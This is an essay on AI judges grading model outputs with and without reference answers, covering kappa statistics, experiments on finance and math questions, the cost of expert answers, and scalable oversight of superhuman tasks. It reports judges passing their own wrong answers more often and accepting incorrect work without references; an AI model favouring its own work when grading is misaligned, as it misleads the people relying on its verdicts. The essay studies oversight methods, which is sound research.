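# Reference answers in AI judging and the problem of tasks humans cannot solve

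## Reference answers, AI judges and the argument about superhuman tasks

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. It reads a question and one or more candidate answers and returns a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", a score from 1 to 10, or a choice between two candidates. Developers use judges because they need far more grading than people can supply. For example, training a model by trial and error can require a verdict on each of a very large number of attempts.

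Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 mostly shares people's preferences between chatbot answers. But people may prefer a wrong answer, such as a confident, well-organised reply to an accounting question that contains the wrong figure. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, therefore tested how well AI judges assess correctness, using business and finance questions. The judges agreed with experts more closely when they had a correct answer to compare with. It is still an open question how well judges perform on tasks so hard that nobody has a correct answer to give them.

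### One question, with and without a reference answer

Zheng and colleagues give a simple example of the difficulty. They asked GPT-4 to judge two answers to a question about the total price of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but one candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 and declared the second candidate right. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question separately, it answered $280. They concluded that the candidate answers had misled it.

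That was reference-free judging: the judge had only the question and the candidates. In reference-guided judging the prompt also contains a reference answer, which is an answer that the judge is to use as a standard. The version of Zheng and colleagues places it between the question and the candidates and tells the judge to begin by comparing the candidates with it. For Benjamin's books the extra slot would hold "$280", and the judge would only have to notice that neither $115 nor $295 matches. (The paper prints no reference-guided verdict for this question, so the example shows how the job changes and doesn't prove that GPT-4 would have done it properly.)

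In the notation of *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a study of judges on question answering, the reference-guided verdict on question $i$ is

$$v_i = \text{LLM}(q_i, r_i, c_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the question, $r_i$ the reference answer and $c_i$ the candidate answer. Take out $r_i$ and what remains is reference-free judging. *VerifyBench* (2025), a test set for systems that grade against references, includes a minimal prompt of that kind: here is a math problem, here is a solution, analyse them and finish with "Yes" or "No".

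The formula does not guarantee that $r_i$ is correct. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write its own references by answering each question before it saw the candidates. Krumdick and colleagues later checked the 40 GPT-4-written references for the math and reasoning questions in that benchmark and found 15 wrong or badly reasoned. It therefore helps to distinguish a reference answer, which is whatever answer the judge has in its prompt, from a gold answer, which people have good reason to trust.

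### The two jobs of a gold answer

A gold answer can go into the judge's prompt as the reference, or it can be kept out of the prompt and used to evaluate the judge. In the second case, someone uses the gold answer to produce gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on candidate answers, and then counts how often the judge's verdicts match them. If $280 is held back in this way, both of Benjamin's candidates get the label "incorrect", and the judge's acceptance of $295 counts as an error.

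*Judging the Judges* (2024) gets its gold labels from human graders, who are told to mark answers as a teacher would mark an exam and to accept any answer that means the same as a reference answer. If the expected answer is "December 20", then "December" fails, while "December 20, in Paris" passes as long as the extra detail isn't wrong. Graders who feel they don't know enough to decide can answer "maybe", and someone then looks at the answer again.

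Krumdick and colleagues used a single set of gold answers for both jobs. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers. The same professionals then graded answers from six models with the worked answers in front of them, under a strict rule that one wrong part makes the whole response wrong. Three annotators marked each response, and the researchers dropped the 14% of cases in which the annotators reached no clear verdict. In one arm of the experiment the judges saw those same worked answers as references. This is a sensible design, but it has a weak spot. A mistake in a worked answer could mislead the judge and the annotators in the same direction, and the score would then record their shared mistake as agreement. (The professionals checked each answer repeatedly, so such mistakes are probably rare.)

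A missing gold answer causes problems for both grading and evaluation. The judge has to grade without its help, and people can't measure how well the judge grades. A judge might grade very well on questions that no one can answer, but its owners would have no labels to demonstrate that.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest score for a judge is agreement, the share of items on which its verdict matches the human one. Where several people vote on each question, Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that one randomly chosen grader of each type will agree on a randomly chosen question. They point out that, by this measure, a judge can agree with humans more than humans agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among the humans is 1/3, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.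 The judge can therefore score higher without being a better grader than they are. On the first-turn questions of their benchmark, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 graded better than a person.

A larger problem is that graders sometimes agree by chance, so agreement rates mean little without a random baseline. The 85% figure excludes ties, so two graders voting at random would agree half the time. With ties included, GPT-4 and humans agreed 66% of the time, compared with 33% for random voting.

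Cohen's kappa builds the baseline in. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical analysis of such statistics, gives it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_c$ is the proportion that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and graders who agree less often than chance get a negative value.

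*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, compares an AI judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same GPT-4o answers. The totals here are sums of the paper's four figures.

| % of answers | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

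Judge and humans agree on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of the answers, so $p_o = 0.883$. For chance agreement, multiply the totals: both would pick "correct" with probability 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447, and both "incorrect" with probability 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, so $p_c = 0.553$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.883 - 0.553}{1 - 0.553} \approx 0.74$$

The paper's own kappa of 0.88 measures agreement between two human raters. The correction for chance agreement is useful because a judge that passed everything would still agree with these humans 72% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

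Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly too strict or too lenient. This judge rejected 10.8% of answers that the humans accepted and passed only 0.9% that they rejected. The paper attributes this to strictness about answers that are true but underspecified. A judge with those two figures swapped would have about the same kappa but would accept far more bad answers.

### Solving a task and checking an answer

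A superhuman task, as the term is used here, is one for which no available person or team can produce a correct answer at affordable cost. If only four people alive could settle a question and none of them will take the job, the task counts as superhuman. So does a question that would take a specialist a month, if the grader has ten thousand like it and an ordinary budget. Whether a task is superhuman therefore depends on the date, who is asking and how much they can spend, so we can infer little from the label about the limits of the human mind.

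The definition is also silent about checking. To check an answer is to tell, at affordable cost and without a gold answer to hand, whether it is correct. People can often do that for problems they couldn't have solved, and sometimes they can't do it for problems they could. All four combinations occur:

| | People can check an answer | People cannot check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **People can solve the task** | Adding up the price of ten books. | Writing a large program with no hidden backdoor. A good team can write one, but it cannot affordably rule out a backdoor in a program of the same size from a stranger. |
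| **People cannot solve the task** | Finding the two large primes whose product is a given 600-digit number. Nobody can find them, but a computer multiplies two proposed primes in an instant. | Predicting the highest tide at Rotterdam in 2060 to the nearest centimetre. Nobody can work it out today or tell whether a given prediction is right. |

The condition "without a gold answer to hand" is needed because a gold answer can let people check answers they otherwise couldn't. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the paper's authors rated the answers. They say they could do this reliably without specialised legal training because each question came with an official answer and the relevant legal documents.

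But a reference is most useful when correct answers look alike. In the backdoor case, the team can write a good program of its own and still learn little by comparing it with the stranger's, because two sound programs can differ in almost every line. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, reports that the problem of scaling human oversight is most acute for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify.

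The prime-number case is a superhuman task by the definition, yet if a machine proposed the right pair of primes, anyone with a computer could certify them. The certified pair would then be a gold answer that no human had worked out. What people can check also depends on their tools. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty.

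### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focus on training models well with limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focus on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal as a protocol that lets a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) stresses accurate training signals on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. In debate, one of the main proposals, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Recursive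 reward modelling builds learned evaluators on top of one another, starting from human judgement. An AI judge is simpler but serves the same purpose when the people relying on it couldn't have graded the answer themselves. These methods are still immature. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

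### The argument

The case against relying on reference answers for oversight runs as follows.

**(1)** A judge is reliable about correctness only on questions that it can answer itself or for which it has a correct reference answer.

**(2)** People can get a correct reference answer only where humans can already solve the task.

**(3)** Humans cannot solve superhuman tasks.

**(A)** So reference-guided judging is unavailable on superhuman tasks.

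**(4)** The results that researchers report for AI judges rest on gold answers.

**(B)** So those results overstate how well judges will oversee frontier work.

Krumdick and colleagues assert premise 1 almost word for word, holding that confidence in a judge requires at least one of the premise's two conditions. This is a minimum requirement, so the question about Benjamin's books is not a counterexample. GPT-4 could answer that question and still misjudged it, which shows only that being able to answer a question doesn't guarantee judging it correctly. A counterexample would be a judge that grades reliably without a correct reference on questions it gets wrong when asked. To look for one, researchers could give the same judge the same candidate answers with and without a correct reference, then sort the results by whether the judge can answer each question itself.

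Premise 1 also allows that a sufficiently capable judge might solve a superhuman task on its own and need no reference. But someone would have to know that it had solved the task. Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge answered correctly from those it didn't because experts had graded the judge's own answers. If people can neither solve nor check a task, a judge may solve it without anyone being able to tell.

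Premise 3 is true by definition, and conclusion (A) follows from premises 2 and 3. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, which looks the most open to challenge of the four. Krumdick and colleagues don't go as far as premise 2. They recommend that people verify references and think this human effort is unavoidable, but they are content for a model to write the answer. The prime-number case shows that people can sometimes verify an answer to a problem they can't solve. Premise 2 should therefore be tested against cases in which a trustworthy correct answer came from something other than a human solver, such as a program's execution or a formal proof. Records of what expert answers cost also matter, because affordability is part of what makes a task superhuman.

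Premise 4 is a claim about published research, and we can test it by checking how each study used its gold answers. If the prompt included them, the judge had help that it will lack on superhuman tasks. If researchers used them only to score the judge, it had no such help, but the study tested it only on questions that somebody could answer. Both kinds of study would count as resting on gold answers, but they support (B) to different degrees.

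Even if we grant all four premises, (B) also requires that much frontier work consists of superhuman tasks and that judges will be unable to do those tasks themselves. Direct evidence is hard to get because nobody can measure a judge's error rate on questions without known answers. Researchers have to use surrogate test sets instead, in which questions with known answers stand in for questions without them. They can withhold the answers from the judge, pick questions it gets wrong when asked, and measure how much less accurately it grades. How well the result applies to frontier work depends on how closely the surrogate questions resemble that work.

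## How much a correct reference helps an AI judge

Premise 1 of the argument is that a judge is reliable about correctness only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference answer. In the published tests, a correct reference helped a great deal on questions the judge would have got wrong, and less on questions it could already answer. It didn't help at all on at least one task with many acceptable answers.

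### Answering before judging

The oldest figures come from MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues released in 2023. For each of ten math questions, GPT-4 compared an answer from LLaMA-13B with one from Vicuna-13B, both weak models. It judged each pair in both orders, for 20 verdicts, and the researchers counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
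|---|---|
| Default: compare the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Step by step: solve the problem, then grade | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 wrote the references in the last row itself, before it saw the candidates, so that row doesn't show the effect of giving the judge a correct answer from outside.

The reference changed the conditions under which GPT-4 solved the problem. The step-by-step prompt also told it to solve the problem first, but it could already see the candidate answers, and in many cases it made exactly the same mistake as one of them. So the experiment shows that the mistake over Benjamin's books was not a one-off, but it barely tests the second condition in premise 1, because nobody gave the judge a correct answer it lacked. The experiment also used only ten questions, so the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be luck, although the drop from 14 to 3 is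 probably too large for that.

### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues ran the test that was missing from MT-Bench. To their 160 finance questions they added the 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, for which they wrote corrected references. The six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses, of which 1,036 had a clear human verdict. In single grading, the judge labeled each of these 1,036 responses correct or incorrect. The researchers also made 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, and the judge had to pick the correct one.

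Five of the six models then served as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, couldn't reliably follow the output format. Each judge evaluated every case five times, and the majority verdict counted. For pairs, each judge also evaluated both orders, and if the verdict changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

These are the kappas for pairs, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

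| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

A human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.14 on questions it could answer and by 0.53 on questions it couldn't. Without a reference, Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

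Single grading is harder because the judge can't compare a good response with a bad one. With a correct reference, GPT-4o improved from 0.46 to 0.59 on questions it could answer and from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions it couldn't. On questions the judges couldn't answer, the plain average over all five was 0.12 without a reference and 0.65 with one.

The same judges graded the same responses well once they had the correct answer, so the responses could be graded. This mostly rules out the possibility that judges err only on unclear questions, where any grader would struggle.

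No judge in this experiment is a clear counterexample to premise 1. Without a reference, the best result on questions the judge couldn't answer is Llama's 0.39, which is better than chance but too low to rely on. A judge can presumably catch some bad answers without knowing the correct one, for instance by noticing an arithmetic error.

The split is rough, though, because each model answered each question only once, at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts. The judge might usually get some of the questions in the "could not answer" columns right, which would make reference-free judging look better there than it is. Another bias makes it look worse. Whenever a judge had got a question wrong, its own wrong answer was among the responses to grade, and judges passed their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

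Krumdick and colleagues conclude that agreement can be high when a judge can already answer the question. In pairwise comparisons, this holds for four of the five judges. In single grading, however, kappas on those questions without a reference range from 0.23 to 0.61, which is not high. Premise 1 still holds because it only gives minimum requirements, but being able to solve a question seems to help a judge much less than having the answer in the prompt.

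### Comparing instead of solving

In one of the finance questions, Abigail leases some telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 at the end of March 2024 and another $9,000 at the end of March 2025. The question is how the lease affects her 2023 financial statements under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

A judge without a reference needs accounting knowledge. It has to know that the standard allows a simplified treatment for items of low value, then add up the payments ($21,000), spread them over two years ($10,500 a year), take nine months' worth ($7,875) and subtract the $3,000 already paid, which leaves $4,875 to accrue. A judge with the reference mostly needs to read carefully, because it only has to look for $7,875 and $4,875 in the candidate answer and check that the reasoning around them isn't nonsense.

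This is the likely reason that a small judge with a reference can beat a large one without. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 68%, so Qwen is plainly the worse accountant. But in single grading with human references, Qwen's kappas were 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't. GPT-4o without references managed 0.46 and 0.16. (The comparison is loose, because each judge has its own list of questions that it could answer.)

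If comparing an answer with the reference replaces solving the question, a judge with the reference should do about as well whether or not it can solve the question. This was roughly true in single grading, where the five judges, given human references, averaged 0.59 on questions they could answer and 0.65 on those they couldn't. Their ability still mattered somewhat when they judged pairs, with averages of 0.86 and 0.74 respectively.

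*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) describes the same pattern in free-form question answering, where models that had failed a question still judged answers to it accurately once they had the reference. Current judging prompts often require only a comparison with the reference. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of factual knowledge, prompts its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the final answer in a response and compare it with the gold target. Its scoring process has no step in which the judge works out the answer itself.

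Comparing a response with a reference takes more than matching words. Krumdick and colleagues also scored responses by their word overlap with the human reference, and by the similarity of numerical representations of the two texts. On pairs of responses, even their worst judge with a human reference beat the best of these methods. Without a reference, some judges did no better than these methods.

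A judge given no reference may make its own. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in short answers. It flagged 20% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and use that as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It does fit MT-Bench, where the judge did better when it had to write down its own answer before the candidates' answers could influence it.

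A judge doesn't always defer to its reference. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave judges wrong references, they saw a few cases in which the judge noticed the mistake and graded the response correctly. But *Judging Against the Reference* documents failures on question answering in which judges disregard correct references that conflict with their own knowledge. Correct answers that the judge finds surprising are the most exposed to this error.

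### Wrong references and verified ones

All this assumes that the reference is correct. To see how much that matters, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, with all five judges:

| Reference in the prompt | Kappa with human experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified as correct | 0.61 |
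| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a human to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the difference between human references and verified GPT-4o references may be partly noise. The researchers conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it, so they accept model answers that people have verified. That seems right for these questions. But the comparison includes only questions GPT-4o could answer, since the others had no correct GPT-4o reference to test. It therefore can't show where a reference would come from when neither people nor the model can answer the question. The researchers also warn that a judge given its own answers as references favours its own responses even more than it does with no reference.

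The wrong references kept the style of the originals but changed the reasoning and the final answer. They did more harm than irrelevant references. This makes sense if the judge compares each response with the reference, because it can ignore an answer to another question but will check a correct response against a plausible wrong answer. The judge's typical error was to reject a correct response.

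In the MT-Bench experiment, Zheng and colleagues counted a failure only when GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct, so their count would miss most of the damage that a bad reference does. Of MT-Bench's 40 math and reasoning references, 15 were unsound.

A rough calculation shows how easily unverified references can cancel their own benefit. Suppose a share $p$ of the references is correct and gives a kappa of 0.61, while the rest are wrong and give 0.21. The mixture beats having no reference only if

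$$0.61p + 0.21(1-p) > 0.46$$

which requires $p$ to be above 0.625. By coincidence, 0.625 is exactly the share of sound references in that part of MT-Bench, 25 of 40. This deserves little weight, because kappas don't average so neatly and some of the 15 bad references had the right final answer with faulty reasoning, which probably misleads a judge less. Still, a reference set that is correct most of the time may be worth nothing.

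Unverified references that the judge writes itself, as in MT-Bench's method, tend to be wrong on the questions where the judge needs help. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa on pairs rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't.

### Generous and harsh verdicts

The kappas above don't show whether a judge without a reference is too lenient or too strict. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages, first checking what each judge knew about the task and then varying whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect decisions in some settings, though this maximum doesn't show how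 many changed in a typical setting. The changes generally agreed with a sample of human annotations. They recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) offers a reason for the generous scores. Its 12 judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. The scores clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses looking strong in isolation. The ratings also changed from one run to the next, so they are partly random.

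Without help, judges are sometimes too harsh rather than too lenient. In the news-summary tests of Kumar and colleagues, a judge with neither the article nor a reference flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors. The difference may come from the prompts. Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to find defects and named the types to look for, while a request for a rating doesn't push the judge toward finding errors. If so, a judge with nothing to compare against relies on what the prompt seems to imply, and a change of wording could make a lenient judge harsh without making it any better at telling good answers from bad.

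For training and oversight, accepting wrong work is usually more worrying than rejecting correct work. Krumdick and colleagues found that human references reduced both errors, so the gain in agreement didn't come from simply making the judges stricter.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

Unlike Abigail's accounts, much of what people ask of AI systems has no single right answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested references on five datasets of general instructions, including chat, summarisation and instructions built to trick judges. For each instruction, the judge chose between two outputs, and the researchers measured how often it chose the one that human annotators preferred. The 11 judges were open models weaker than GPT-4o, which wrote the references.

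The judges' average accuracy rose from 73.7% without a reference to 79.1% with one. Random choice would score 50%, so chance-corrected accuracy rose from about 0.47 to 0.58. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*, and they warn that raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance, systematically overstates how well a judge can discriminate. The gain from a reference was real but modest compared with the gain on the finance questions that judges couldn't answer.

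The results depended heavily on how the prompt told the judge to use the reference. An older prompt included the same GPT-4o references but gave little guidance on using them, and it reached only 74.0%, hardly better than no reference. The prompt that reached 79.1% tells the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each output matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it.

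Weak judges benefited most. Mistral 7B, the weakest, rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, and Llama 3 8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%. Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.4%. The references also had to come from a reasonably good model to help. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.4% on four of the datasets with references from Tulu 2 7B, a much weaker model, compared with 83.2% without references.

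Shi and colleagues then had two small models grade their own outputs, with or without references, and trained them on the verdicts. On two standard benchmarks, the models trained on verdicts made with references scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on verdicts made without them. Better grading therefore produced better models, at least according to the AI judges that score those benchmarks.

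Kumar and colleagues provide the sharpest contrast between kinds of task. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge short answers to factual questions, half of them correct and half made up, and sentences from news summaries, some of which misreported the article. They varied whether the judge also saw the source material, a reference, or both. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items the judge catches and the share of good items it accepts, so 0.5 is chance.

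| What the judge saw besides the candidate | Question answering | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No source and no reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Source and reference | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

On question answering, the reference helped the judge more than the source did. This is partly because a correct candidate repeats the reference, so the judge can easily recognise it. Made-up answers give a fairer comparison, and the judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the source.

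On summaries, the reference alone did not help the judge, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when given only the article, and 70% when given both. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed two bridges and a school, and the reference summary mentions only the bridges. A candidate summary that mentions the school is accurate, but a judge comparing it with the reference finds no support for that sentence and reports an error. The researchers think the judge made this kind of mistake, relying on the easy comparison with the reference instead of the harder search through the article.

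The result held up when they repeated the test. They had predicted it before running the reference tests, but they recorded the prediction in a private repository that outsiders can't check. The question-answering test was exploratory. Both tests used a single judge.

References can help with judging summaries. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, which consists of summaries written to particular instructions, the reference raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. The difference from Kumar and colleagues' results may come from what the judge is asked to do. If it has to choose between two summaries, both will depart from the reference somewhere, and the closer one is often better. But a judge that rules on each sentence separately can mistake every harmless departure for an error. The instruction to mark down material beyond the reference may have helped Shi's judges, but in sentence-by-sentence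 judging it would encourage the errors that Kumar and colleagues found.

Comparing an answer with a reference works well only when correct answers resemble the reference in whatever respect the judge is checking. Finance calculations and short factual answers meet that condition. Summaries, and other tasks where two good answers can look quite different, meet it only loosely.

### Newer judges

Krumdick and colleagues tested judges from 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since then. References may not help a strong judge from 2026.

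Better judges should gain less from references on average, even if premise 1 is true. With references, GPT-4o gained 0.14 on pairs from questions it could answer and 0.53 on pairs from questions it couldn't. If these gains could be averaged, a judge that solves 68% of the questions would gain about 0.26 overall, and one that solves 95% would gain about 0.16, even though a reference would help just as much on each question it gets wrong. The average gain over a whole benchmark therefore becomes a poor test of premise 1 as judges improve. The relevant questions are those the judge still fails, and an old benchmark may have few of them left.

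Human-corrected references seem to help stronger judges by a few points, much less than the gain on the finance questions. On the general instructions of Shi and colleagues, references that GPT-4o wrote for itself raised its accuracy only from 86.8% to 87.6%. On the set built to trick judges, where people corrected some of the references, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.4% with no reference to 88.4%, and the newer GPT-4.1's rose from 85.3% to 88.6%. In both cases, the corrected references removed about a fifth of the errors the judge made without a reference.

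*L2-Bench* (2026) tested more recent judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, by comparing their verdicts with those of human raters on a model's answers to 48 tasks in second-language teaching. A prompt with an expert reference did as well as a plain prompt or slightly better, but one that combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning did worse than the plain prompt. The reference may have helped so little because modern judges know enough about language teaching to grade without it. It could equally be because, again, many answers are acceptable, and two good answers to a teaching task needn't have much in common. The experiment didn't separate the tasks the judges could do from those they couldn't, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

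Kumar and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model in any of these studies, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three models judged whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but offered almost no gain in accuracy when the document was missing.

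The striking Opus result is about missing source documents, not missing reference answers. No judge, however clever, can tell whether a particular document supports a claim without seeing the document. But a better judge may already know the answer to an accounting question, so the Opus result can't show that a frontier judge needs a reference for questions of that kind.

Repeating the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues would settle the matter if it used the strongest current judges and questions hard enough that those judges still get many wrong. Nobody seems to have published such a repeat. It would need experts who can write correct answers to questions the best models get wrong, and the finance questions already took about an hour each to write and verify.

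## What expert-written references cost

Krumdick and colleagues' 160 finance questions took about an hour each, including checking, or four weeks' work for one person. References were harder to get in most other documented projects. Difficult questions take longer to write, fewer people can check them, and someone has to find and fix the errors that slip through. As references become harder to get, more tasks count as superhuman.

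### Finding people who know the answer

Even with web access, skilled non-experts are a poor substitute for experts. Rein and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote the questions so that other experts could verify them but outsiders couldn't simply look up the answers. According to *ATLAS* (2025), a later science benchmark that borrows some of GPQA's methods, experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered 34% correctly.

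The 65% figure also means that an expert disagreed with the key on about a third of the questions. Many of these disagreements were presumably the expert's own mistakes, but a project that uses a second expert to confirm its answers has to spend time finding out which ones.

Expertise can also be very narrow. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems for training models, hired four PhD students as reviewers. Each received about 1,000 problems and reviewed only those that felt familiar enough. They were paid $26 per review to judge whether the question was clear and complete, and checking an answer would presumably cost more.

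The other pay on record is a poor guide to a market wage. Krumdick and colleagues used nine salaried analysts, who got no extra pay. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, mostly at a three-day workshop. The host institute covered travel and accommodation for outside participants, but nobody was paid for questions.

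*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) offered prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. This attracted nearly 1,000 contributors for $500,000, or $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, most of which can't have won a prize. That was very cheap, but I wouldn't expect co-authorship to attract the same people every month.

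### Writing questions that models get wrong

The questions on which judges most need a reference answer also take the most effort to produce, because question writers have to discard any that models answer easily.

Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went to human reviewers, who narrowed them down to the 2,500 public questions and a private test set. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) uses 413 questions about European business decisions, each with a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. The authors likewise kept rewriting until a model's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts per question. As models improve, such filters reject more questions, so a useful reference becomes more expensive even if experts' wages stay the same.

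The form of the answer matters as much as its difficulty. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, requires every answer to be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more, as one of its problem writers explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Nobody has to check a proof, so the benchmark can hold hundreds of problems. First Proof, which asks for proofs, works in batches of ten problems because human checking takes so much time.

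Short answers also make the judge's work easy. Phan and colleagues use o3-mini to check every model's answers against the answer key, although o3-mini answered only 13.4% of the text-only questions correctly.

There is no such shortcut for open-ended work. Arnal and colleagues at Sovrano AI asked their question authors to write full answers to only 33 of the 413 questions. These references were good by the paper's own standard. Blind graders passed 92.4% of them, while the best model passed on 56.9% of all 413 questions. But most of the human effort went into grading. Two experts graded six model answers to each question, and each expert spent about five hours per question, for a total of about 4,130 hours (413 × 2 × 5).

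Those hours produced gold labels for six models, and a seventh would need new ones. An expert's answer could serve every later model if a judge could grade reliably against it. Reliable grading is doubtful for business advice, where Arnal and colleagues found that automatic grading fell short of their experts.

### Checking and correcting the answers

Expert review catches many mistakes and still lets some through. *Humanity's Last Exam* had two rounds. In the first, between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees helped the author improve each question, and in the second the organisers and selected reviewers decided what to accept. *ATLAS* sent each problem to two or three experts and then to a senior reviewer. In a sample of 50 problems that the senior reviewers rejected, 16% had a wrong answer or fact and another 14% had an error in a calculation or derivation. All 50 had already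 passed the first set of experts. (The sample contains only rejected problems, so it can't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.)

The mathematicians in Leipzig had to write out a full solution after submitting their answer, which exposed mistakes in several cases. An AI review then flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and three removals. Later testing led to corrections to four more answers. Three were changed to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given, but the fourth corrected answer differed from the model's. So models can reduce the work of checking, but someone still had to decide when the model was right.

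FrontierMath needed much more repair. As Stump and colleagues recount, Epoch announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch released a corrected set in which it had revised 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The review had therefore found errors in 42%. About 300 of the 350 problems had been in place since March 2025, so many of the errors probably stood for over a year.

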